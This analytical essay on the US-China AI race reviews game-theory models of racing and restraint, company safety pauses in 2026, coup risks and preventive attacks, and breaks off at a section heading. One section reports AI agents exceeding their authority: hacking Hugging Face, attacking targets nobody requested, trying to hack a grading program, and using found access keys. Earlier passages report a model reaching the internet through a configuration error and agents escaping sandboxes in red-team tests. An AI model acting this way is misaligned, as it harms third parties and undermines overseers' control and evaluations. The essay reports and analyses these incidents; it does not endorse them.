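In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries that each choose normal or accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. The model assumes that one of them will build AGI first. That country receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which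 is below one half.

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating when its rival doesn't. If *A* is 12, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, this gain is 3. At a cost of 2, both countries accelerate. At a cost of 4, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual acceleration also remains stable.

Acceleration always remains a stable outcome in this model because *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so joining in adds no danger once the rival has accelerated. This is a strong assumption, and Abraham and colleagues list it among those that future work could change. In the example with payoffs of 10 and −10, restraint was the best choice even against a rival that raced, because a mutual race was much more dangerous than a one-sided one.

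They then let the countries choose again and again, with a probability *p* in each round that nobody builds AGI yet. Before AGI arrives, each country earns something from ordinary AI: *C* a round if both are careful, and *F* if it accelerates while the other is careful. If each country must stick to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

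Suppose the temptation to accelerate exceeds the downside by 1. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to yield only 0.11 more per round than acceleration to sustain cooperation. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to yield 1 more. A belief that AGI is close therefore makes cooperation harder, even if nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

Countries that can react to each other can also cooperate by each threatening to accelerate forever if the other accelerates once. This works if AGI is probably some way off and each country does better under years of mutual restraint than under years of mutual acceleration. Each must also be able to tell when the other accelerates.

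*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is less hopeful. Root begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both choose sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds and the chance of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the situation less stable. Conditions in which the two might cooperate to prevent proliferation appear only when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

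Repeating the game can support cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model but makes it harder in Root's. One plausible reason is that a threat to punish cheating later does little to deter it if the cheater may by then have a weapon that prevents punishment. In both RAND papers, cooperation becomes possible when the shared danger is large compared with the prize. Neither paper can establish how large the danger is, though the prospects for cooperation depend almost entirely on it.

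### When one state is ahead

The United States and China aren't identical, although the simplest RAND model assumes they are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard that each choose to race or to pause work on superintelligence. It assumes a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a state that raced wins, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. It measures the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

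Their formulas give two thresholds for a winner-takes-all contest between evenly matched states that both have a fairly clear idea of what building superintelligence requires. A mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state will pause while its rival races only once that ratio reaches about 8.9. Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust dilemma.

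If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both sides behave the same way, it will pause even against a racing laggard once the figure passes about 1.4. But the laggard won't pause, even if the leader does, until the figure reaches about 3.6. Between those values the leader pauses and the laggard races, because cutting corners is the laggard's only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It is close to what American opponents of a pause fear China would do.

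A mutual pause is easier to sustain when rivals are less certain what it takes to build superintelligence, or when the winner gains a smaller advantage. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold for a stable pause between evenly matched rivals from 1.6 to about 0.8, because neither can be confident that a sprint would succeed. Cutting the winner's advantage by 30 per cent lowers it nearly as much. A state can therefore make a pause easier to agree on by persuading its rival that AI won't be decisive.

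One experiment offers a little support for the laggard's part of this story. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found no significant difference in how safely people behaved when the maximum risk was 90 per cent rather than 60 per cent, although the researchers had expected more caution at the higher risk. Participants' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. Their position in the race and what their rivals had done mattered more. Governments may behave differently from volunteers in a game, but the result suggests that warning a laggard about danger may achieve less than the formulas imply.

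### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. They identify two assumptions behind the American case for a race, accept both for the sake of argument, and examine what would follow. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational and well informed, and care most about their own survival.

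Getting close to winning the race would be dangerous. If an American project was about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, a Chinese government that cared most about survival would have good reason to attack the project first. The United States could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China expected to win. But if China didn't understand the stakes, it wouldn't be racing. Huge data centres are hard to hide. And if China expected to win, the race would have to be close, which would leave no time for safety.

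Spying doesn't remove the danger. The United States loses its lead if China can steal the results, but China has a stronger motive to attack if it can't.

An AI that gave one state a decisive advantage would also be harder to control, because only very fast progress would put that state out of a close rival's reach. Researchers would have to control systems far more capable than any they had tested their methods on, with hardly any time to invent new methods. Losing control would be especially dangerous because the AI could defeat every army in the world.

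Even a state that kept control of its AI might not like the result. A small group commanding AI capable of overpowering China could also use it to overpower the rest of the United States, which makes a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think this risk undermines the aim of defending democracy, particularly since a race requires secrecy and leaves little time for public debate.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Even quite poor inspections could therefore give a state enough confidence to hold back.

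The argument is strong against anyone who says that superintelligence would be decisive but treats the race as an ordinary technology programme. It is weaker as a proof that states will cooperate. Katzke and Futerman write that a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both sides prefer restraint. But in the example with payoffs of 10 and −10, a state will still race alone if the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, and will prefer restraint only if the chance exceeds 10 per cent. Several smaller risks could together pass that threshold, such as a 5 per cent chance of losing control, 4 per cent of nuclear war and 3 per cent of a coup, if each was as bad as the disaster in the example.

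They also give a case in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it regards Chinese domination as no better than losing control, it will race, because that carries the smaller risk. It will choose not to race if an agreement can bring the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

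### A rival that doubts the danger or breaks its promise

Katzke and Futerman's argument in *The Manhattan Trap* depends on both governments seeing the danger. If one state expects the higher level of risk in the table and the other expects the lower, the less worried state will race whatever its rival does. The more worried state knows this, so it has to choose between −15 if it races and −18 if it holds back, and it races too. Perfect inspections would only confirm that its rival was racing. This is the best reply to the paper, because scientists dispute how large the risk is, and game theory gives no reason to expect two governments to agree about it.

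Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried. They cite open letters, polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety in October 2023 and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI summit the following month. But this evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from Western countries. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Roussel and colleagues also report that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

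A less worried state might still sign an agreement, because it prefers mutual restraint (4) to a mutual race (−5). It would then be tempted to cheat (7). Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, soon enough for the other state to race on equal terms. Cheating is then worth

7 × (1 − *d*) − 5 × *d*,

which is less than 4 if *d* is above a quarter. This supports Katzke and Futerman's view that inspections needn't be perfect. But they do need to be fast, and "soon enough" might mean a few weeks if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

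*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms, each unsure whether the other is rational or will never stop. A firm that stops cannot restart. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At moderate trust, both firms may stop at once, or both may keep racing. As firms get faster at detecting that a rival has stopped, outcomes can get worse before they improve. A firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, so neither stops.

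Fudenberg and Koh quote Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who both said at Davos in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if everyone else did. Those are the preferences of players in a trust dilemma. Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

The dispute over whether inspections are feasible is partly about one theory. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses and the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. Otherwise inspectors must look at so much that they learn other secrets. Katzke and Futerman apply this test to superintelligence and find arms control promising, because a project would need enormous, visible data centres, and because a technology that doesn't exist yet isn't part of anyone's economy. But Vaynman and Volpe, in their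 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military versions are often the same.

Vaynman and Volpe seem closer to the truth about AI as companies now build it. The laboratories that talk about superintelligence sell their models to the public and train them alongside commercial work, so an inspector would struggle to tell work on a chatbot from a bid for superintelligence. A limit on the largest training runs would be easier to check, though Katzke and Futerman concede that this would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks. This might build some trust, but it wouldn't stop a race.

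### What the two governments say and do

American officials often talk like players in a prisoner's dilemma. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, describes a contest for global dominance in AI. Two months earlier, an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause. In January 2026, the Pentagon's AI strategy said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment. In terms of the example, this amounts to claiming that disaster is unlikely enough to make racing worthwhile.

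Chinese leaders describe the contest differently. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that China must recognise its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts. He stressed self-reliance and practical applications, and also warned of unprecedented risks. Three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. The government published its "AI Plus" policy that August and gave it prominence again in the five-year plan of March 2026. The policy is mainly about getting AI into factories, services and public offices, and it isn't a plan to build superintelligence first.

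Calls for cooperation are easy to make, and a state that is behind benefits if the leader slows down, whatever it thinks of the danger. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected global governance of AI by international bodies, and he repeated this in Delhi in February 2026. That position doesn't rule out a narrower agreement between Washington and Beijing, such as their 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons.

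The two governments' actions fit the models less well than American officials' statements do. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government that expected the winner to dominate the world would hardly sell its main rival the means of winning. Chinese regulators reportedly told companies in 2025 to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, to help domestic suppliers. That makes sense for a country preparing for a long competition, but not for one trying to reach superintelligence as fast as possible. The United States has since moved toward restricting China's access to rented computing power, so the government's view of the prize may be changing, or different officials may hold different views.

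The models treat each country as a single player, which may be their least realistic assumption. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the companies. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also race each other, and would probably do so even if China had no AI industry. Abraham and colleagues also note that the United States may care more about building the best models and China more about spreading AI through its economy. If so, the two countries have partly different goals, and each could get much of what it wants without the other losing.

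That could change if each side takes the other's public statements seriously. In the simple games, a state treats its rival's choice as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing makes the rival more likely to race, which reduces the benefit of racing. Public statements can also make a rival more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei has written of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", and that Chinese and Russian leaders can read this as a threat. At the higher level of risk in the example, China should hold back as long as it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the United States will hold back too. An American plan called *Winning the Race* gives China a reason to lower its estimate of that chance.

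## What racing does to safety and to control of AI

A developer that spends three months testing a new model gives its rivals three months to catch up. It keeps its lead if the nearest rival is seven months behind, but if the rival is only one month behind, it loses first place and perhaps some customers or, if the developer is a state, the military advantage it hoped for. A developer therefore risks more by taking the same precautions when competition is close.

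Safety work is also hard to rush, because much of it has to happen in order. Researchers can't study how a model misbehaves until they have the model, and they need to understand that model before they use it to build the next one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers would need enough time at each stage even if AI did most of the safety research.

### Spending a lead on safety

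If close competition discourages caution, a large lead should leave more room for it. In his 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that only a "healthy lead" would give democracies a margin for error.

In May 2026 Anthropic described two ways in which a "neck-and-neck" race between American and Chinese companies could reduce safety. Companies would feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also considers Chinese developers less careful. It says that by 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests made using a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are a reason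 to worry about a Chinese lead, but they don't show that close competition causes carelessness, since the American companies were in the same race.

According to Bauschard's summary, Amodei argued in September that democracies can slow their AI development only by the length of American companies' lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. By slowing, he means taking longer to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm the result, without halting training.

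A state can use its lead to stop AI development briefly or to slow it for longer. If China keeps up its present pace, a seven-month American lead allows a complete stop of seven months, or 14 months at half speed, before China catches up. Either option delays the most dangerous models by seven months. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, but the present lead would provide little more than half of one year.

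He hopes to lengthen the lead by denying China chips and preventing the theft of models. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he believes these measures could widen it over the next three to five years. But he also worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, which could be well before the lead widens.

The rule may be too strict, because it takes China's pace as fixed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States so closely. Chinese companies distil American models, read American research and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise expects that slowing American companies would slow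 China.

If China loses *k* months of progress for every month that American companies give up, a lead of *L* months pays for a delay of

*L* / (1 − *k*)

months. With a seven-month lead and a *k* of one half, American companies could delay by 14 months before China drew level. Nobody has measured *k*. It would probably be small at first, while Chinese developers could still learn from existing American models, and larger once they had nearly caught up.

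Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a lead of a few months matters less than the American advantage in computing power, which he puts at nine to one. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast once both had equally good models. The United States could then give up some of its lead, match China's pace with only part of its chips, and use the rest for safety and security. The argument is much less convincing if export controls fail, or if China pools its chips and American companies can't.

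Many precautions would use up very little of a lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would set the United States back only 1 or 2 per cent in the race. Amodei's rule matters mainly for a long slowdown.

### Whether leaders give up their lead

A lead helps safety only if the leader gives some of it up. Since 2023, American models have been ahead of Chinese ones by an average of seven months, and for most of that time American companies used their lead to sell products and train the next model. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair argument for 2023, but a leader could put off slowing down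 every year by saying that researchers will learn more from next year's models.

Several companies share the US lead, so if Anthropic stopped for seven months, OpenAI would probably overtake it long before a Chinese company did. Amodei therefore wants companies in democracies to agree on common limits. He says some of these limits would be legally difficult and need government support.

Racing to build a lead can also use up the time the lead was meant to provide. Suppose the leader is 24 months away from a dangerous level of AI and the follower is 31 months away. If the leader doubles its speed, it gets there in 12 months. If the follower keeps to its old pace, the leader then has 19 months to study the dangerous system and make its AI safe. But if the follower speeds up too and stays seven months behind, it arrives after 19 months instead of 31, and the leader still has only seven months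 for that work.

The second outcome seems more likely because China has stayed close behind American companies so far. Chip controls avoid this problem because they lengthen the lead by slowing the follower, though the follower may see them as a reason to act before the gap grows.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if the safeguards weren't adequate. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei proposed much the same rule for democracies in September.

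Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives another reason to distrust rigid rules. If a company commits to a fixed list of safety requirements, he wrote, unimportant ones are likely to take up 95 per cent of the work, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. That is a good reason to revise the list, but it doesn't explain why a pause should depend on how far behind competitors are.

Anthropic has also sped up while its chief executive asks for a slowdown. It gave METR access to internal data and staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports the assessment's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution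 to research probably explains most of the increase.

This differs from June, when Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's reviewers could see scores for unreleased models, which Epoch AI's index leaves out. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

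OpenAI, by contrast, stopped work several times. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and resumed it 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired these before it resumed training. OpenAI now runs frontier training without internet access.

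OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The press reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. But by late November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*).

These decisions show that a company under heavy commercial pressure will still stop when something goes wrong. They are weaker evidence that it will slow down in advance. Parrack uses them to argue that rushing may not save time, since pauses, failed training runs and the cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

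Anthropic's decision of 30 November is better evidence that a company will give up part of a lead for safety. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and began moving more than 100 other employees. It said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had listed its shares only 11 days earlier, so it had public shareholders who might prefer it to hurry.

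Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and Anthropic's smaller research projects continue. Even if a company working at twice last year's speed stopped completely for six weeks, its progress over the year would still equal 92 weeks of work at last year's speed.

Amodei says voluntary measures aren't enough. His November essay asks for federal law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists that limit among the essay's five principles. OpenAI's response to one voluntary pledge supports Amodei's view. In September Sam Altman, its chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the agreements fall short of the pledge.

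Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Slowing everyone equally could help Anthropic keep its lead. That doesn't make Amodei's proposal wrong, but it is a reason to have someone else set the pace.

### Commercial pressure and military pressure

The pauses and broken promises of 2026 come from companies competing for customers, staff and investors. In a January essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that the commercial race would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", meaning the danger of AI acting on its own against people's wishes. The claim that states competing for military power would behave the same way is an inference.

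A company may sincerely fear China and also find that fear useful, which can make the two kinds of pressure hard to separate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms have used competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2018, for example, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Amodei supports regulation, but he also told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" to say China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down.

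The evidence about governments consists mostly of statements by officials. President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions on military use, but that dispute was about how the armed forces could use the model, not how carefully it was tested. There is no well-documented case of a government skipping safety tests on its own AI because a rival was catching up, although such a decision would probably be secret.

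Older weapons programmes make the inference plausible. The Soviet Union hurried its first nuclear-powered missile submarine, K-19, into service to catch up with the United States. In July 1961 one of its reactors lost its coolant at sea. The submarine had no backup cooling system, so crew members improvised one, and eight of them died of radiation poisoning within weeks.

The pressure to neglect safety could be stronger or weaker in a military race than in a commercial one. A government that fears conquest has more at stake than a company that fears bankruptcy, and it can keep its accidents secret. But a government doesn't lose customers when a system is a month late, and it can fund safety research that earns no money.

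### When AI agents exceed their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Amodei describes a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading the test.

Parrack lists several other cases in which OpenAI's agents used a German software wiki as a message board, took US Census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

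A state gains a military advantage from better AI only if the AI follows its orders. Amodei's virtual country of 100 million geniuses would be powerful because its members could work together on whatever the government wanted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also worked together, but on something their owner had not authorised.

A similar failure in a military system could be much more serious. An agent ordered to map an enemy's power grid might switch the grid off, or break into the enemy's nuclear warning network to get useful information. The enemy would reasonably blame the state that sent the agent, and might not believe the action was an accident.

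Poor control also makes an AI lead less useful, even when nothing goes wrong. A commander who doesn't trust an AI system will make people approve each step, which gives up much of its speed, or will keep it out of the most important operations. A rival with slightly worse but more reliable AI might then get more use from it. If racing leaves less time to make AI reliable, a state can increase its lead on tests while gaining little that it would trust in military operations.

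The incidents so far did little economic damage, and OpenAI was able to suspend its models. The incidents show that capable agents sometimes exceed their authority, but not that a government would lose control of a superintelligence. Amodei's forecast of a swarm that could take over the internet is his judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. Still, the incidents occurred at companies that employ many of the world's specialists in controlling AI, and an army in a hurry would be unlikely to do better.

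### Who would command the AI

Perfectly obedient AI would create a different danger, because whoever commanded it might no longer need anyone else's cooperation. A president or general who wants to seize power today depends on thousands of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. Amodei warned in June that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to reject. AI could also work out the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available information. He thinks these abilities, together with AI's rapid progress, create the conditions for a "surprise seizure of power".

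Amodei's warning covers democracies as well as China. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wants democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He also warns about companies, and cites the East India Company, which acquired some of the powers of a state. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Altman has likewise named the concentration of power in one person or company as one of the two main risks of AI, along with loss of control, and both men run companies that could acquire such power.

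Amodei suggests several protections:

- A court or legal panel could have an off switch for autonomous weapons.
- The law could ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country.
- Developers could train the weapons themselves to respond to legitimate oversight.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action could have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

These measures would help more against a government that broadly respects the law than against a leader who is trying to escape it. A court can stop a general because other people carry out the court's orders, and people would also have to enforce a legal ban against someone with an army of machines. An off switch works only if the leader can't disable it. Training weapons to recognise legitimate authority requires reliable control that AI companies don't yet have.

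A larger lead increases the danger of the coup that Katzke and Futerman describe, because no foreign power would be strong enough to intervene. Putting all American AI work into one government project would end the race between American companies and let the government decide how much of the national lead to give up for work on safety. But it would also put the best AI under a single command. Several competing companies can limit each other's power, but they would keep racing.

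Competition already limits what outsiders can check. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thinks that publishing a guide to faster progress would have increased the danger. He may be right, but any developer in a close race could say the same, and a government could add that the information was a military secret. Legislators and judges would then have to supervise the people in charge of the AI without knowing what it could do.

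## How a state that is falling behind might respond

A state that is losing an AI race can try to catch up, protect itself against whatever the leader builds, or slow the leader down. The most dangerous way to slow the leader is a preventive attack, which a state makes because it expects to be weaker later. As Military Strategy Magazine explains, a preventive attacker responds to what a growing rival might one day be able to do, not to any aggression. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 is an example. A pre-emptive attack instead hits an enemy who seems about to attack, and the usual example is Israel's strike on massed Egyptian forces in 1967.

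### Why decline can lead to war

In 1941 Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70 per cent of the American navy's strength to about 30 per cent by 1944, because the United States was building so many ships. The United States had also cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan attacked that December, although many of its leaders doubted that it could win a long war. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller uses Japan as an example of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similar desperation if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

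War is expensive, so both sides should in principle prefer a deal that gives the declining state roughly what it could win by fighting. But if the United States were about to gain decisive superiority, even a sincere promise to China never to use it would not bind later presidents, so China would have to trust every future American government. Fearon made this "commitment problem" a standard explanation of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

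In a simple version of the decision, a preventive attack looks worthwhile to a leader if

*b* × *u* × *D* > *W*.

Here *b* is how much the attack lowers the rival's chance of gaining decisive superiority, *u* is the chance that the rival would use that superiority against the attacker, *D* is the loss if it did, and *W* is the expected loss from attacking. Suppose domination and nuclear war would each bring a loss of 100. If an attack lowers the rival's chance of superiority from 40 to 20 per cent, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival would use it, the attack reduces the expected loss from domination by 0.2 × 0.5 × 100, or 10. A 10 per cent risk of nuclear war would cancel that gain. A leader who was certain that the rival would use its superiority would accept a risk of up to 20 per cent.

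The opportunity to attack ends when *b* falls, for example because the rival moves its AI project underground. A leader who expects an attack to be useless next year has a reason to order it this year, even if the rival has done nothing new.

### RAND's estimate of the danger

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine how these pressures apply to AGI. RAND also published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, his newsletter, quotes its four variables:

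- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, which includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands

A state that is falling behind is most likely to attack if its leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first state to build AGI to keep its lead. An attack is less likely if AGI diffuses slowly, because the trailing state can hope to catch up.

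Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. That is plausible, because a state that already has AGI knows that it works and may have better weapons, while a trailing state would have to attack a stronger rival over something that might never exist. If they are right, the greater danger may be that the United States attacks a Chinese project just behind its own. That possibility is harder to dismiss because Stokes advises Washington to run an exercise on how it might stop China from developing AGI.

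The history of nuclear weapons also suggests that preventive attacks on great powers are unlikely. The United States rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union. In 1963 and 1964 it considered attacking China's nuclear sites but decided against it, and China then tested a bomb. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and, in 2007, a reactor in Syria, but both countries were much weaker and neither had nuclear weapons. No state has made such an attack on a nuclear-armed power in peacetime. The results have varied. Syria didn't rebuild its reactor, but Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium.

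### How belief in a first-mover advantage changed advice

A RAND exercise called Two Moonshots gives some evidence about how beliefs affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. In each, a group advised the American president, and someone playing the national security adviser guided the discussion. The participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, claiming that its AI had passed a performance threshold that counted as AGI.

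Participants who thought AGI would give the first state to build it a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

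Nearly everything depended on technical judgements that the participants couldn't easily make. They had to judge whether China could reach AGI in a year and whether the company's claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last.

The exercise supports RAND's view that beliefs matter, but it can't show how often a real government would choose an aggressive response. The players knew from the scenario that China was rushing towards AGI, whereas real intelligence reports might leave this in doubt. People who already favoured confrontation may also have been readier to believe in a first-mover advantage, in which case the belief didn't cause the advice. And recommending a risky policy in an exercise is easier than ordering one, or than having to respond to one as China's leader.

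### The trailing state's options

| Option | What it could achieve | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster imitation | Keeps the lag to months | Requires chips and access to the leader's methods |
| Espionage | Supplies the leader's latest model and early warning of its plans | A stolen model ages quickly |
| Alliances | Add chips, money or military help | Few countries have what the trailing state needs |
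| Sabotage | Delays the leader, perhaps without revealing who did it | The leader repairs the damage and improves its security |
| Strikes on data centres | Destroy computing power | They are an open act of war against many targets |
| Blockade or invasion of Taiwan | Cuts the supply of new chips | The leader keeps the chips it has |
| General war | Could stop the leader's programme for years | Nuclear retaliation |

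The milder options may suit China well. Mueller points out that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use in its own economy and armed forces. In that case, an attack on American laboratories would destroy the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

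If it were falling behind, China would gain less from alliances than the United States would in the same position. Russia could offer China energy, warheads and help with missile warning, but not advanced AI chips. The United States' partners would be much more useful, since the best chips and chipmaking machines come largely from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

A trailing nuclear power can also make its own deterrent harder to destroy. Fearon doubts that AGI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, so he thinks coming second doesn't justify panic. He passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai and Russia in Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them.

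Nuclear weapons are worse at protecting a state's less important interests. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AI effectively on the battlefield might seize marginal territory even from a nuclear power, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, though from forces without nuclear weapons. He thinks a premeditated nuclear first strike is unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

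### Sabotage and attacks on data centres

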